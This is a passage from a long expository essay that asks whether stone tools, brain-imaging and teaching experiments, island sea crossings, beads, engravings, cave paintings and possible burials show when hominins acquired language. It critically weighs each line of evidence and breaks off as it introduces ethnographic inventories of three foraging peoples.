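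The difference in complexity is probably real, but many skilled actions have nested steps. The linguist Ray Jackendoff gives the example of making coffee, in which loading the machine includes putting the coffee in, which includes fetching the can and measuring out the right amount. An adult can also handle nested structure without using grammar. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with brain damage who could no longer reliably work out who did what to whom in a simple sentence, but could still solve arithmetic problems with brackets. The men had spoken normally for most of their lives, so their cases don't show that someone could acquire this ability without language.

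Another weakness in the argument is that a finished object may not show how its maker organised the steps. Three nested cups look the same whichever strategy the child used. Stone is more informative, because flake scars overlap and archaeologists can often tell which blow came first, but they cannot tell from the order how the knapper grouped the blows. Someone who followed two simple rules, "if the edge is weak, strengthen it" and "if the edge is strong, strike it", would also alternate between preparing and thinning. Grouping changes the meaning of a sentence; for example, "old men and women" may or may not include young women. It has no comparable effect in knapping, because a flake comes off the same way however the knapper thought about the sequence. Mark Moore, who described Acheulean knapping as hierarchically organised, later ran the random-flaking experiment, in which orderly patterns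 of scars appeared without any plan.

Toya and Hashimoto used a computer simulation to study why nested assembly might evolve. Their simulated agents made objects out of parts, either by adding one part at a time or by setting aside a half-built unit and attaching it later. Both methods could make the same objects, but nested assembly had two advantages. It gave an agent more ways to reach the same product, so a mistake was less likely to ruin it, and it let the agent use the same half-built unit in different products. The agents did not communicate. Toya and Hashimoto suggest that the ability first evolved for making things and was later used for language. A simulation can't establish that this happened, but if they are right, a handaxe made in nested steps is evidence of an ability later used for language, and its maker may not have had language.

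### Toolmakers in the scanner

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is the brain's best-known language region, and damage in and around it often impairs speech. In 2008 Stout's team scanned the brains of three archaeologists who were expert knappers. Late Acheulean toolmaking produced more activity than Oldowan flaking in the right-side counterpart of Broca's area. In most people, however, the left side of the brain handles most language processing. *The Manipulative Complexity of Lower Paleolithic Stone Toolmaking*, a study of knappers' hand movements, calls the extra activity on the right "unexpected" if toolmaking and language evolved together.

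Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, followed six archaeology students at the University of Exeter as they learned to knap. The students practised for an average of 167 hours over 22 months, and the team scanned their brains at the start, middle and end. Nobody can knap inside a scanner, so the students watched videos of half-finished tools. A red dot marked where the next blow would land, and a white patch showed the flake that blow was meant to remove. In some trials the students judged whether the blow would produce that flake. In others they judged whether it was the right place to strike, given what the toolmaker was trying to make.

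The students got better at the second kind of judgement but not the first. Those who judged the Acheulean videos more accurately also made thinner handaxes, whereas success at Oldowan flaking was not clearly related to their judgements. In a small region near the top of the left frontal lobe, activity varied with the question, the type of tool and the stage of training. By the last scan, this activity was higher when the students made more correct judgements about strategy. The correlation was only 0.29, or about 9 per cent of the variation, and was based on 48 measurements from six people. The pattern over time was also more complicated than the team had predicted.

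Stout and colleagues conclude that making handaxes, unlike simple flaking, depends on monitoring and manipulating information, which is the job of the central executive in Baddeley's model of working memory. Their evidence that making handaxes involves judgement is stronger than their evidence for the role of the specific brain region. But their conclusion is about cognitive control, and people can decide where to strike next without putting it into words, so even a much larger study with the same result would not be evidence of language.

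In *Shared Brain Lateralization Patterns in Language and Acheulean Stone Tool Production*, Uomini and Meyer (2013) compared toolmaking and language in the same people. They used ultrasound probes on the head to measure how fast blood flowed through the two arteries, one on each side, that supply most of the brain's outer surface. Ten experienced knappers alternated between working on a handaxe for about 30 seconds at a time and hitting a granite cobble without trying to shape it. In the language task, they alternated between silently thinking of words beginning with a given letter and resting.

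On average, blood flow shifted to the left side of the brain when people thought of words and to the right when they knapped. But people whose flow shifted further left than average in one task tended to shift further left, or less far right, than average in the other. This correlation was strong between two and seven seconds after the tasks began, at 0.86, but fell to 0.27 between 10 and 15 seconds.

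A simpler explanation would be that some people's blood flow responds more strongly on one side whatever they are doing. Uomini and Meyer point out that earlier studies found no such correlation between thinking of words and various visual tasks, including driving in a simulator. That answer is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the same ten knappers had also done one of those visual tasks. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.97. Each artery also supplies such a large area that knapping and thinking of words could use different regions within it.

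The most informative brain study varied how people learned to make stone tools. Putt, Wijeakumar and colleagues (2017), in *The functional brain networks that underlie Early Stone Age tool manufacture*, measured brain activity with near-infrared light, which leaves people free to move their arms. Their 31 participants learned to make Oldowan and Acheulean tools, some with spoken instruction and some without. The right-hand counterpart of Broca's area, a region associated with language, was active only in people who had learned with speech. Acheulean toolmaking otherwise engaged regions involved in visual working memory and action planning, a network that pianists also use. Putt and colleagues suggest that Acheulean toolmaking may have closer evolutionary ties to playing music than to using language.

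Killin and Pain (2022), in *How WEIRD is Cognitive Archaeology?*, interpret this result to mean that people taught in words may silently repeat their instructions as they work. Stout's 2008 study did not control for how its three experts learned. Activity in a language region could therefore result from modern teaching, and working the stone might not require it.

### Why a shared region is weak evidence

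Even if every study agreed on the region, activity there would be weak evidence of language, because most parts of the brain contribute to many activities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region is active in nine out of ten language tasks and in six out of ten other demanding tasks. Activity there is then only 1.5 times as likely during a language task, so observing it would raise a 50 per cent chance that the person was using language to 60 per cent. The real rates would have to be far apart before activity in one region could identify what a person was doing.

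Old brain tissue also takes on new uses through evolution and learning. Reading is a clear example, because writing is too recent for a reading region to have evolved. When children learn to read, parts of their visual system adapt to the task, and Killin and Pain describe how this shifts face recognition towards the right side of the brain. Reading and seeing therefore share brain tissue in literate people, but this doesn't mean that people who recognised faces 100,000 years ago could read. Similarly, a region might have served toolmaking for a million years before it was used for language.

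Toolmaking and language share some brain regions, but researchers still debate whether both use them for the same job, according to *Language as a Tool*, a study of tool use and linguistic skill. This overlap would be expected if the two abilities evolved together, but also if language arrived much later and reused existing regions.

### Teaching people to flake stone

The social argument starts from the long time it takes to learn toolmaking. A family that could pass these skills on faster would have an advantage. *The origins of language in teaching* also argues that teaching signals had to be learned rather than inborn, because early humans probably had more varied tools and ways of finding food than apes do, and these customs changed faster than an inherited set of calls could.

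Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested how much different kinds of teaching helped 184 students at the University of St Andrews learn to strike flakes from flint. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain, who then taught the second, and so on for up to ten students. After a five-minute lesson, each student made as many good flakes as they could from one core. The team weighed, measured and graded all 6,214 pieces of flint larger than two centimetres. The table gives the team's estimates for the first student in each chain.

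| How the student learned | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Watched the tutor at work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Tutor could also slow down and adjust the student's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Tutor and student could also gesture | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Tutor and student could also speak | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

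Students taught with speech made about 60 per cent more usable flakes than those who had seen only finished flakes, and their blows were roughly three times as likely to succeed. Merely watching a tutor work made little difference. The share of usable flakes improved most when the tutor could also slow down and adjust the student's grip, still without gesturing or speaking. These benefits faded as the skill passed along the chains, and by the fifth student the groups performed about equally well. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to the very short lessons, and accept that with much longer ones the groups might have reached the same level.

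They conclude that because each richer form of teaching helped, reliance on stone tools would have favoured the evolution of teaching and eventually of language. They also suggest that teaching, or a simple early form of language, may have been necessary to make Acheulean tools. Following this suggestion, Key imagines *Homo erectus*, with language and handaxes, living alongside a species of *Paranthropus* that had only Oldowan tools and no language.

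The St Andrews results are good evidence that teaching helps beginners, but also evidence that simple flaking doesn't require it, because students who had never seen anyone strike a flake still made about 16 usable ones. The people Snyder and colleagues tested also worked out flaking without a teacher. Nobody in the St Andrews experiment tried to make a handaxe. An ability also does not evolve just because it would be useful. Young chimpanzees take years to learn to crack nuts and would presumably benefit from being told how, but chimpanzees have not evolved language.

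### Silent teachers

The St Andrews students who could speak could also gesture, so the experiment did not measure the effect of speech alone. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, separated speech from gesture. One skilled tutor gave 61 students five-minute lessons in simple flaking, and another ten had no instruction.

| Instruction | Students | Average share of flakes that were usable |
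|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15% |
| Speech alone | 23 | 19% |
| Gesture alone | 27 | 27% |
| Gesture and speech | 11 | 30% |

Students taught by speech alone did no better than those who had no teaching, on this measure or on three others. Gesture alone did not differ significantly from gesture and speech together. But the combined group had only 11 students, so a modest benefit from adding speech could easily have gone undetected, and that group had the highest average for quality. The experiment is much stronger evidence that speech is a poor substitute for showing someone what to do than that adding speech to gesture doesn't help.

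If speech helps people learn to make tools, it should help most with difficult techniques. Cataldo and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments. Putt and colleagues taught handaxe making to 13 people with speech and 11 without, and found no difference in three measures of the handaxes' quality. The group taught with speech made worse flakes, perhaps because they copied the instructor's technique before they had the skill to carry it out. Kazuo Ohnuma and colleagues taught the Levallois method to two groups of ten, one with speech and demonstration and the other in silence, and also found no difference. The instructor judged only whether each person had succeeded, so the study may have missed smaller differences.

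Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech among 30 novices and concluded that their results favoured a technological origin for language. Morgan and colleagues also report strong evidence that speech outperformed gesture across their six measures taken together, although Cataldo and colleagues object that no single measure showed a significant difference. Speech may therefore speed up learning somewhat. But to infer language from a tool, an archaeologist would need a Stone Age technique that people can learn only with words, and none of the experiments has found one.

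Speech may have evolved for reasons other than toolmaking. Cataldo and colleagues suggest that it may have helped people deal with one another, and cite a study of the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who devote about 80 per cent of their evening conversation to social matters and stories. If early speech was mostly of this kind, we could learn very little from stone tools about when it began.

### By sea to Flores and Sulawesi

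Stone tools found on Flores, in Indonesia, are just over a million years old. Even when the sea was more than 100 metres lower than today, at least 19 kilometres of water separated the island from its neighbours to the west. In 2025 Budianto Hakim, Adam Brumm and colleagues reported seven stone artifacts from Calio, on the island of Sulawesi to the north. They are at least 1.04 million years old and may be as old as 1.48 million. Deep water also cut off Sulawesi, so hominins had crossed the sea to at least two islands by about a million years ago.

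Barham and Everett argue that *Homo erectus* must have settled Flores on purpose, in boats or on rafts, and that people need language to build them, store food and water, and plan the voyage. Storms or tsunamis could instead have washed hominins out to sea on mats of vegetation. Sulawesi has several macaque species of its own, whose ancestors must have crossed from Borneo without boats. People can survive such a journey too. After the 2004 tsunami, a ship rescued an Indonesian man who had drifted for about eight days on floating trees and debris.

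The best argument for deliberate crossings is that founding a population required enough men and women to arrive together or within a few years of one another. Accidental crossings over hundreds of thousands of years might or might not have achieved this. The Sulawesi dates show that hominins crossed more than one stretch of water, which counts slightly in favour of skill. But the main current through the region runs from north to south, so hominins already living on Sulawesi could have drifted to Flores.

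### Botha's six steps

In *Did Homo erectus Have Language?* (2024), the linguist Rudolf Botha divides this argument into six inferences and requires each one to pass three tests. It has to start from well-supported facts or conclusions. It needs a warrant, an if-then claim that permits the step, backed by a bridging theory. Its conclusion has to be about something clearly identified. The table applies this analysis to Flores.

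| Step | Support | Botha's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stones are tools | Flake scars and edge damage that natural forces are unlikely to have caused | Sound |
| The tools are about a million years old | Direct dating of the layers that held them | Sound |
| *Homo erectus* made them | Fossils about 700,000 years old that resemble a dwarfed descendant of the species | Sound |
| The makers crossed open sea | Flores was an island throughout the period | Sound |
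| They built complex craft and navigated | No remains of any craft, and simpler ways to cross | Unsound |
| They had language | Depends on the previous step | Unsound |

The fifth step fails because it rests on the claim that *Homo erectus* could not have reached Flores without complex craft. They might have drifted there, or crossed by deliberately holding on to a bundle of bamboo. Robert Bednarik has built bamboo rafts with simple stone tools and sailed them across such straits. Like the Kon-Tiki voyage, this shows only that a crossing by raft was possible. Barham and Everett also call deliberate settlement the more parsimonious explanation, but Botha objects that they do not explain how it is simpler. The modelling study they cite argues that a freak natural event such as a tsunami could plausibly have carried early hominins to an island.

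The last step would need its own justification even if someone found a million-year-old raft. Barham and Everett hold that joining parts into a whole for an imagined purpose requires symbols. But New Caledonian crows have assembled tools from pieces that were useless separately, and crows have no language. Botha adds that the conclusion is unclear, because Barham and Everett treat language sometimes as a form of communication and sometimes as a kind of behaviour, while others use the word to mean a mental faculty.

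The third step may be less secure than Botha allows, because the oldest hominin fossils on Flores are some 300,000 years younger than the oldest tools, and some researchers think the island's small hominins descended from an earlier, smaller-brained species. The step is weaker on Sulawesi, where nobody has found hominin fossils of that age. A similar argument about Crete is weaker still, because archaeologists dated many of the tools there indirectly, from their style and the surrounding geology, and the island has no *Homo erectus* fossils.

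Dividing the argument this way shows that the excellent evidence for the first four steps does not support the fifth. Better dates from Flores or Sulawesi would not change the case for language. Botha concludes only that the sea crossings are not good evidence that *Homo erectus* had language, not that it lacked language.

### Everyone in the experiments could talk

The brain scans and the teaching experiments both use living people to find out what toolmaking requires. Killin and Pain object that most of these people come from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. The studies in this section relied largely on university students and archaeologists in Britain and the United States. People elsewhere may differ from them even in basic perception. In one illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines appear unequal. American undergraduates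 saw the lines as equal only when one was about 20 per cent longer than the other, while the illusion hardly affected San foragers in southern Africa.

This matters particularly for the teaching experiments, because students have spent most of their lives learning from people who explain things in words. Killin and Pain quote the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of forager children, who get little direct instruction. Adults give them tools and materials, offer occasional advice and let them join in. A child raised this way might learn more from watching a knapper than a student at St Andrews does, and less from an explanation.

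Researchers could address this problem by repeating the experiments in other societies, and portable equipment makes that possible even for brain studies. Killin and Pain would trust the results more if they held up across a broad sample. But any sample of living people would include only *Homo sapiens*. In an account of their work for The Leakey Foundation, Putt's team wrote that "we can assume" the brain areas active in modern toolmakers were also active in the distant past. Whether that assumption holds depends on how similar the brain of *Homo erectus* was to ours, which nobody knows.

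Every human society has language, so researchers have no group without it whose toolmaking they could study for comparison. These experiments therefore cannot measure P(object | no language), the most important number in the odds formula. The closest cases are some deaf adults who grew up without learning any sign language. Some of them have learned practical work by watching others, but they usually invent their own gestures and live among people who talk. Apes are also an imperfect comparison. Morgan and colleagues note that the modest knapping skills of bonobos such as Kanzi may depend on their earlier training in communicating with symbols.

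The same difficulty limits the experiments with silent teachers. They show that nobody has to speak during the lesson, but the students could still think in words, name the parts of the stone to themselves, and understand a nod or a pointing finger as people who have always had language do. A hominin without language would have had to learn from the same demonstration without these advantages, and no experiment has tested whether that is possible.

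## Do beads, pigments and engravings show symbolic thought?

Objects with no practical use might show whether their makers had language, even if stone tools can't. Some archaeologists and linguists think that beads and engraved patterns had agreed meanings, as words do, and that only people with language could have made them.

### From beads to grammar

In *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, set out the best-known version of this argument. They regard language as a way of computing, which people may or may not use to communicate. In their view, its core operation is merge, which joins two items into a set and can then join that set to something else. "The" and "apples" make {the, apples}, and adding "ate" makes {ate, {the, apples}}. They think an operation this simple could have appeared suddenly, and they turn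 to archaeology to find out when.

Bolhuis and colleagues exclude stone tools as evidence of symbolic thought, because people can learn to make them by imitation alone, and rely instead on objects made as symbols. The earliest they regard as undisputed are pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old, from several African sites, and engraved pieces of ochre about 80,000 years old, from Blombos Cave in South Africa. By then people with modern anatomy had existed for about 100,000 years. Bolhuis and colleagues infer that the brain was ready for symbolic thought long before anyone used it that way, and that language was the most plausible trigger for the change.

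The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued for a genetic change about 50,000 years ago. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* (Hillert, 2015) lists him and Chomsky among those who trace language to a sudden mutation in the last 50,000 to 100,000 years. The Blombos excavators drew a similar conclusion from their finds, writing that sharing the meaning of the engravings arguably relied on "fully syntactical language" (quoted in Wong, *Ancient Engravings Push Back Origin of Abstract Thought*).

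Tattersall (2019), in *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, explains why symbols and language should go together. Modern people divide the world into discrete mental symbols and recombine them by rules, much as they combine words. Tattersall also wants the evidence to include several similar objects from the same context, because a language belongs to a community. This is a sensible precaution against one-off finds, and it also lets Tattersall set aside the Neanderthal evidence, such as eagle talons notched for stringing, as isolated cases.

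The objection to stone tools also applies to beads, because a child can learn to pierce and string shells by watching. Beads are better evidence than handaxes only if they had a meaning, which is the point in dispute. Even a real symbol need not involve merge, the operation that combines words into phrases, because a badge can mean something without being part of a sentence. In *The mystery of language evolution* (2014), Hauser, Yang, Tattersall, Chomsky and colleagues accept that nobody knows when the capacity for grammar evolved, although they think the African finds point to a "language of thought".

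More recently, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) argued for a date for language without using artifacts. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, they reason that every living population has language, so the capacity must be older than the first split between the ancestors of living people. From 15 genetic studies they put that split at about 135,000 years ago, though the ranges of the individual estimates together span 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. The argument assumes that later interbreeding did not spread the capacity from one branch to another.

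Miyagawa and colleagues, again including Tattersall, think language made symbolic behaviour routine from about 100,000 years ago. On their dates, people had the capacity for language for some 35,000 years before they regularly left symbolic objects behind. The oldest beads would therefore show only that language existed by the time they were made. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, place its origin at least half a million years ago, before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, argues in reply to Bolhuis and colleagues that language evolved gradually from much older abilities.

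### What people did with ochre and beads

Ochre is an iron-rich mineral that gives a red or yellow powder. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* reports that people used it both for practical purposes and to decorate their bodies, and that excavators have found more than 8,000 pieces of ochre-like material at Blombos. People at Sibudu mixed it with gum to make glue. In experiments, it has also helped preserve hides and protect skin from the sun. A scraped lump of ochre therefore shows that somebody wanted powder, but not whether they wanted it for a symbolic purpose.

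About 15 of the Blombos ochre pieces, or roughly one in 500, have engravings. Some may be accidental, because scraping ochre for powder leaves parallel scratches, and a collection of thousands should include a few tidy sets by chance, but the best pieces can't be. On one of them, the engraver ground a face flat, cut a row of crossing lines into it and added long lines above, below and through the middle. Whoever did this wanted a pattern, though the pattern may not have meant anything.

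Archaeologists have found about 40 small sea-snail shells with holes in them at Blombos, dating from around 75,000 years ago. People probably wore them as beads, because the shells have patches rubbed down by a string or a neighbouring shell. The holes alone would not show this, since shells often get holes on the beach.

In *Neanderthal cognitive equivalence*, Garofoli (2015) concludes that wearing shell beads requires neither abstract concepts nor elaborate reasoning about other minds. Perception and memory may be enough. For example, someone who has often seen respected hunters wearing shells may treat a stranger in shells with respect, without having a concept of rank or working out what the stranger wants others to think. Garofoli discusses the ornaments of late Neanderthals, but the same argument applies to the Blombos beads.

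### Signs that are not symbols

Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026), in *Symbolism Without Symbols?*, break the usual reasoning into three steps: an object with no apparent use must be an ornament, ornaments are symbols, and symbols are evidence of symbolic behaviour. They think the step from ornament to symbol most needs a bridging theory and usually lacks one. Botha had accepted this step for the sake of argument when analysing the claims about language at Blombos.

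Their objection uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between icons, indices and symbols. An icon resembles what it refers to, as a portrait does. An index has a physical or causal connection with it, as smoke has with fire. A symbol refers by convention, as a dove does to peace. If the members of one group habitually wear a certain kind of bead, the bead indicates the group in the way an accent indicates where someone grew up, without anyone having to agree on a meaning. A wedding ring is a symbol in this sense, but most jewellery and lipstick are not.

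An archaeologist can't show that a bead was a symbol without knowing the convention that gave it meaning, and nobody recorded that convention. Archaeologists also use different standards for calling an object symbolic. Some count any local style, others require a convention, and many cite earlier papers that called similar objects symbolic. In *Decoding the Blombos Engravings, Shell Beads and Diepkloof Ostrich Eggshell Patterns*, Hodgson (2014) complains that archaeologists define "symbolic" too loosely and apply it indiscriminately.

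Kuipers and colleagues recommend not inferring symbolic thought from an object unless something connects it to symbols known from history. Archaeologists can still learn from ornaments without making that inference. In 2022 Jennifer Miller and Yiming Wang used the style of ostrich-eggshell beads to trace contacts between African populations over 50,000 years, and their method hardly depends on whether the beads meant anything.

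However, rejecting the inference from beads to language altogether seems too strict. If hominins with language were much more likely than others to make beads, a long tradition of beads would still be evidence of language, even if nobody could tell what the beads meant. The strength of that evidence depends on how often creatures without language decorate things.

### Vultures, bowerbirds and chimpanzees

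Animals quite often colour, decorate or make things. Bearded vultures colour their feathers with ochre, possibly to signal status. Male bowerbirds build structures to attract females and decorate them with carefully chosen objects, and some paint the walls with chewed plants. In 2010 John Endler and colleagues reported that great bowerbirds arrange stones, shells and bones by size, with the largest furthest from the female's viewpoint, which creates an illusion of perspective. Wild orangutans make "dolls" out of leaves and cuddle them.

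Some of these habits are also local traditions. Kuipers and colleagues describe a chimpanzee named Julie, who began wearing a stalk of grass in her ear for no apparent reason. Others in her group copied her and kept doing it after she died. Archaeologists have used style as a sign of symbolism, and one of their definitions of style, repeated patterning restricted to a certain place and time, fits the grass stalks. Sperm whale clans also have their own arbitrary patterns of clicks, which seem to mark membership much as ethnic markers do among people.

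*All that glitters is not gold* (2025) introduces the term "false symbols" for non-symbolic things that invite a symbolic interpretation because they seem special and have no use. Its main example is primate art. In the 1950s the zoologist Desmond Morris gave paint to a young chimpanzee named Congo, who produced about 400 pictures, many with a recognisable fan of strokes. An archaeologist who found those pictures without knowing who painted them might well call them abstract art.

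The archaeologists' criteria may be too loose, or some animals may use symbols. Either way, decoration without language is common enough that we can't treat language as necessary for it. The argument from beads to language is therefore a causal-association inference, which needs support from other evidence. Bowerbirds and vultures are such distant relatives of ours that they give only a rough idea of how often hominins without language would have made beads.

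### Did the engravings change as signs would?

The engravings at Blombos and on ostrich eggshells at Diepkloof Rock Shelter changed over more than 30,000 years. Early ones are mostly parallel lines, while later ones are more symmetrical and include cross-hatching. In *The evolution of early symbolic behavior in Homo sapiens*, Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if people use an object for something, successive makers will tend to improve it for that use, so the way the engravings changed might reveal what they were for. The table of the team's five experiments is based on COBE Lab's *Why humans started using symbols*.

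| What participants did | Result for later engravings | What the change would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a pattern shown to one eye while colours flickered in front of the other | They noticed them sooner | Catching the eye |
| Reproduced a pattern from memory | They were more accurate | Passing on a tradition |
| Judged how likely it was that a person had made the marks | They thought it likelier | Looking deliberate |
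| Judged whether patterns came from the same site | They found it easier | Marking a group |
| Told individual patterns apart | They found it no easier | Standing for different things |

The last result matters most for language, because signs with different meanings have to be easy to tell apart. Children have trouble with "b" and "d", for example, because the letters look alike. The engravings became better decorations and better markers of a local tradition, but they did not become easier to tell apart from one another. Tylén and colleagues found no clear indication that the engravings referred to particular things.

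That is weaker evidence than a change in the opposite direction would have been, because the patterns may have been distinct enough from the start or may all have had the same meaning. *Lessons for Theory from Scientific Domains Where Evidence is Sparse or Indirect* also points out that such experiments use modern people as stand-ins for ancient ones. The participants grew up with writing and printed patterns, which may affect what they remember easily or take to be deliberate.

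The same problem affects *Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings*, a brain-imaging study from 2019. If modern viewers process the engravings as they do meaningful images, this may be because they have spent their lives looking at images and text.

A later study by Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues, *Investigating the cultural evolution of the Blombos and Diepkloof engravings*, amounts to a simpler-route test. It used eight chains of eight people. The first person in each chain saw an early engraved pattern for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory by placing and rotating lines on a screen. The next person copied that version, and so on. New participants then took the original five tests using the resulting patterns.

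In the experiments, copying alone made the patterns more noticeable, easier to remember and more likely to look deliberate, even though the participants had no use for the patterns and no meaning to attach to them. The same three trends at Blombos and Diepkloof are weak evidence that the engravings had a purpose, because people with ordinary memories would have produced these trends just by copying. The copied patterns did not match the original engravings on other measures, including how easily people could tell one pattern from another. Tylen, Qvist and colleagues conclude in *Reconstructing early human symbolic evolution using transmission experiments* that mental biases and limited memory are only part of the explanation.

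Later objects give a better chance of finding a system of signs. In February 2026, Christian Bentz and Ewa Dutkiewicz published an analysis of more than 3,000 marks on about 260 objects from caves in southwest Germany, most of them around 40,000 years old. They found that sequences of crosses, dots and lines were statistically similar to those on the earliest proto-cuneiform tablets from Mesopotamia, and unlike modern writing. By studying a whole collection, they avoided picking out only the most impressive piece. But decoration can also repeat regularly, as knitting patterns do, so the statistics do not establish that the marks recorded anything.

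### Who painted the Spanish caves?

To infer an ability from a mark, researchers have to know who made it. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues reported that paintings in three Spanish caves were more than 64,000 years old. They included a ladder-shaped sign at La Pasiega, a hand stencil at Maltravieso and red stains on mineral formations at Ardales. The earliest modern humans the team knew of in Europe arrived at least 20,000 years later, so the team attributed the paintings to Neanderthals.

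They had dated thin mineral crusts that grew over the paint. Water seeping through rock carries dissolved uranium but almost no thorium, so a new crust starts with uranium alone. The uranium slowly decays into thorium, and the balance between the two shows how long the crust has been there. In a simplified form, where the ratio compares the radioactivity of thorium-230 with that of uranium-234:

thorium/uranium ratio = 1 − 2^(−age / 75,600 years)

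The paint must be at least as old as the crust on top of it. But the formula for the crust's age works only if nothing has entered or left the crust since it formed. In 2020 Randall White and more than 40 colleagues objected that water can wash uranium out of thin crusts and make them look too old. A 40,000-year-old crust should have a thorium-to-uranium ratio of 0.31, and a 65,000-year-old crust a ratio of 0.45. If the younger crust had recently lost about a third of its uranium, its ratio would also be 0.45, and modern humans could have made the painting beneath it.

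Hoffmann's team had anticipated this problem. They sampled the crusts layer by layer and found that the layers got older towards the paint, as they should in an undisturbed crust. Uneven leaching would probably have upset that order, though uniform leaching would not. White's group wanted a second dating method, such as radiocarbon. Radiocarbon can't date anything much older than 50,000 years, but it could show whether a crust is younger than that.

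The attribution to Neanderthals also assumes that no modern humans were there at the time. In 2022 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues reported a modern human tooth about 54,000 years old from Grotte Mandrin in France, which moved the known arrival of modern humans in western Europe back by some 10,000 years. Another such find could make modern humans the likely painters, even if the Spanish dates are correct.

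The finger marks at La Roche-Cotard, a cave in central France, are better evidence that Neanderthals marked walls. In 2023 Jean-Claude Marquet and colleagues reported that sediment had sealed the cave by about 57,000 years ago, a date that doesn't depend on uranium dating, and that all the tools inside were of a kind associated with Neanderthals in the region.

A find from Indonesia shows how much researchers rely on surrounding evidence to decide who made a painting. In January 2026 Adhi Agus Oktaviana, Maxime Aubert and colleagues reported a hand stencil at least 67,800 years old on Muna, an island off Sulawesi. It is about as old as the one Hoffmann's team dated at Maltravieso, and both teams dated their stencils from uranium in the crust. Neither stencil has a fossil of its maker beside it. Oktaviana's team attributed theirs to modern humans, mainly because such people were probably on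 their way to Australia at about that time.

### A bear bone with holes

In 1995 Ivan Turk's team found part of a young cave bear's thigh bone at Divje Babe, a cave in Slovenia. It has two round holes in a line and what may be the remains of others at its broken ends, but it is unclear whether anybody made the holes. The bone came from a layer with Neanderthal tools, and later dating put it at between 50,000 and 60,000 years old. If it is a flute, it is the oldest known musical instrument, well over 10,000 years older than the one from Hohle Fels.

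Carnivores also make holes in bones. In 1998 Francesco d'Errico and colleagues examined bones from cave-bear dens where no people had lived and found holes of similar size and shape. The same year, Philip Chase and April Nowell pointed out that an animal had gnawed both ends of the Divje Babe bone. Turk's team replied that a bite strong enough to make such holes would probably have split the bone, and that the opposite side has no matching tooth marks. They also showed that pointed stone tools can punch similar holes and leave few traces.

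Musicians have played tunes on replicas, which shows that a bone with these holes can work as a flute. Like the Kon-Tiki voyage, this shows only that something was possible, and it doesn't show that anybody made the holes for that purpose.

The number of bones matters more, because cave-bear dens contain thousands of them. If carnivores left two neat holes in a line on one bone in 5,000 (an invented figure), archaeologists who looked through 10,000 bones would expect to find two such "flutes", and would notice them because they look like flutes. The Hohle Fels instrument does not have this problem, because it has tool marks that no carnivore could have left.

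Other natural processes can also leave marks that look human-made. *Neural correlates of perceiving and interpreting engraved prehistoric patterns as human production* showed people 21 real engravings alongside surfaces with natural marks, including those left by gnawing, plant roots and blood vessels.

### Graves and engravings in Rising Star

In June 2023 Lee Berger's team claimed that *Homo naledi*, a species with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, had dug graves for its dead and engraved the cave walls nearby. The bones lie in very hard-to-reach chambers deep in South Africa's Rising Star cave system and date from between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. If the team is right, behaviour that many archaeologists treat as symbolic did not require a large brain.

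The journal eLife published the papers with the referees' reports, which were highly critical. To show that somebody dug a grave, an excavator normally has to find the edge of a pit and show that its filling differs from the sediment around it and that sediment covered the body before the body fell apart. The referees thought the team had not ruled out that the bodies decayed in natural hollows and sediment later slumped over them. In 2024 Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the team's chemical data and found no evidence that the filling of a supposed grave differed from the surrounding soil.

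The team published a revised burial paper in 2025, with much more detail about the sediment and the positions of the bones. It persuaded some of the referees but not others. It remains possible that *Homo naledi* deliberately left bodies in the cave without burying them, which would still be remarkable.

The engravings are more doubtful. The 2023 title described them as "Made by Homo naledi". The revised version is titled *An initial report of circa 241,000- to 335,000-year-old rock engravings and their relation to Homo naledi*, and its abstract describes "what appear to be engraved abstract patterns". The marks include deep lines and cross-hatching on a dolomite pillar, in and around existing cracks. Dolomite can weather into a network of crossing grooves, and critics want microscopic evidence that a tool made the marks.

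Nobody has dated the marks themselves. The ages in the title are those of the bones in the cave, applied to the marks because no other ancient hominin is known to have entered these chambers. But modern cavers had been there before Berger's team arrived in 2013, and the same reasoning would wrongly date a line scratched by one of them to about 300,000 years ago.

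## Does missing evidence show a missing ability?

Archaeologists also draw conclusions from objects they have not found. Klein, who dates fully modern language to about 50,000 years ago, points out that most older African sites have produced nothing that anyone has proposed as symbolic. The archaeologist Steven Mithen wrote in 2013 that people were unlikely to have made art in perishable materials without also making some in bone and stone. The argument that some Neanderthals could not make fire is based on how few burnt tools they left. All three arguments assume that people with an ability would leave lasting traces of it. Researchers can test that assumption on living people, whose abilities are not in doubt.

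### What three foraging peoples would leave behind

*Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) uses lists of nearly everything that three African peoples made. The Hadza live in the savannah of northern Tanzania, the Mbuti in the Congolese rainforest, and the G//ana (the slashes stand for a click) in the Kalahari in Botswana. All three lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the 1960s and 1970s, when ethnographers compiled most of the lists. They have complex languages, myths, rituals and music.

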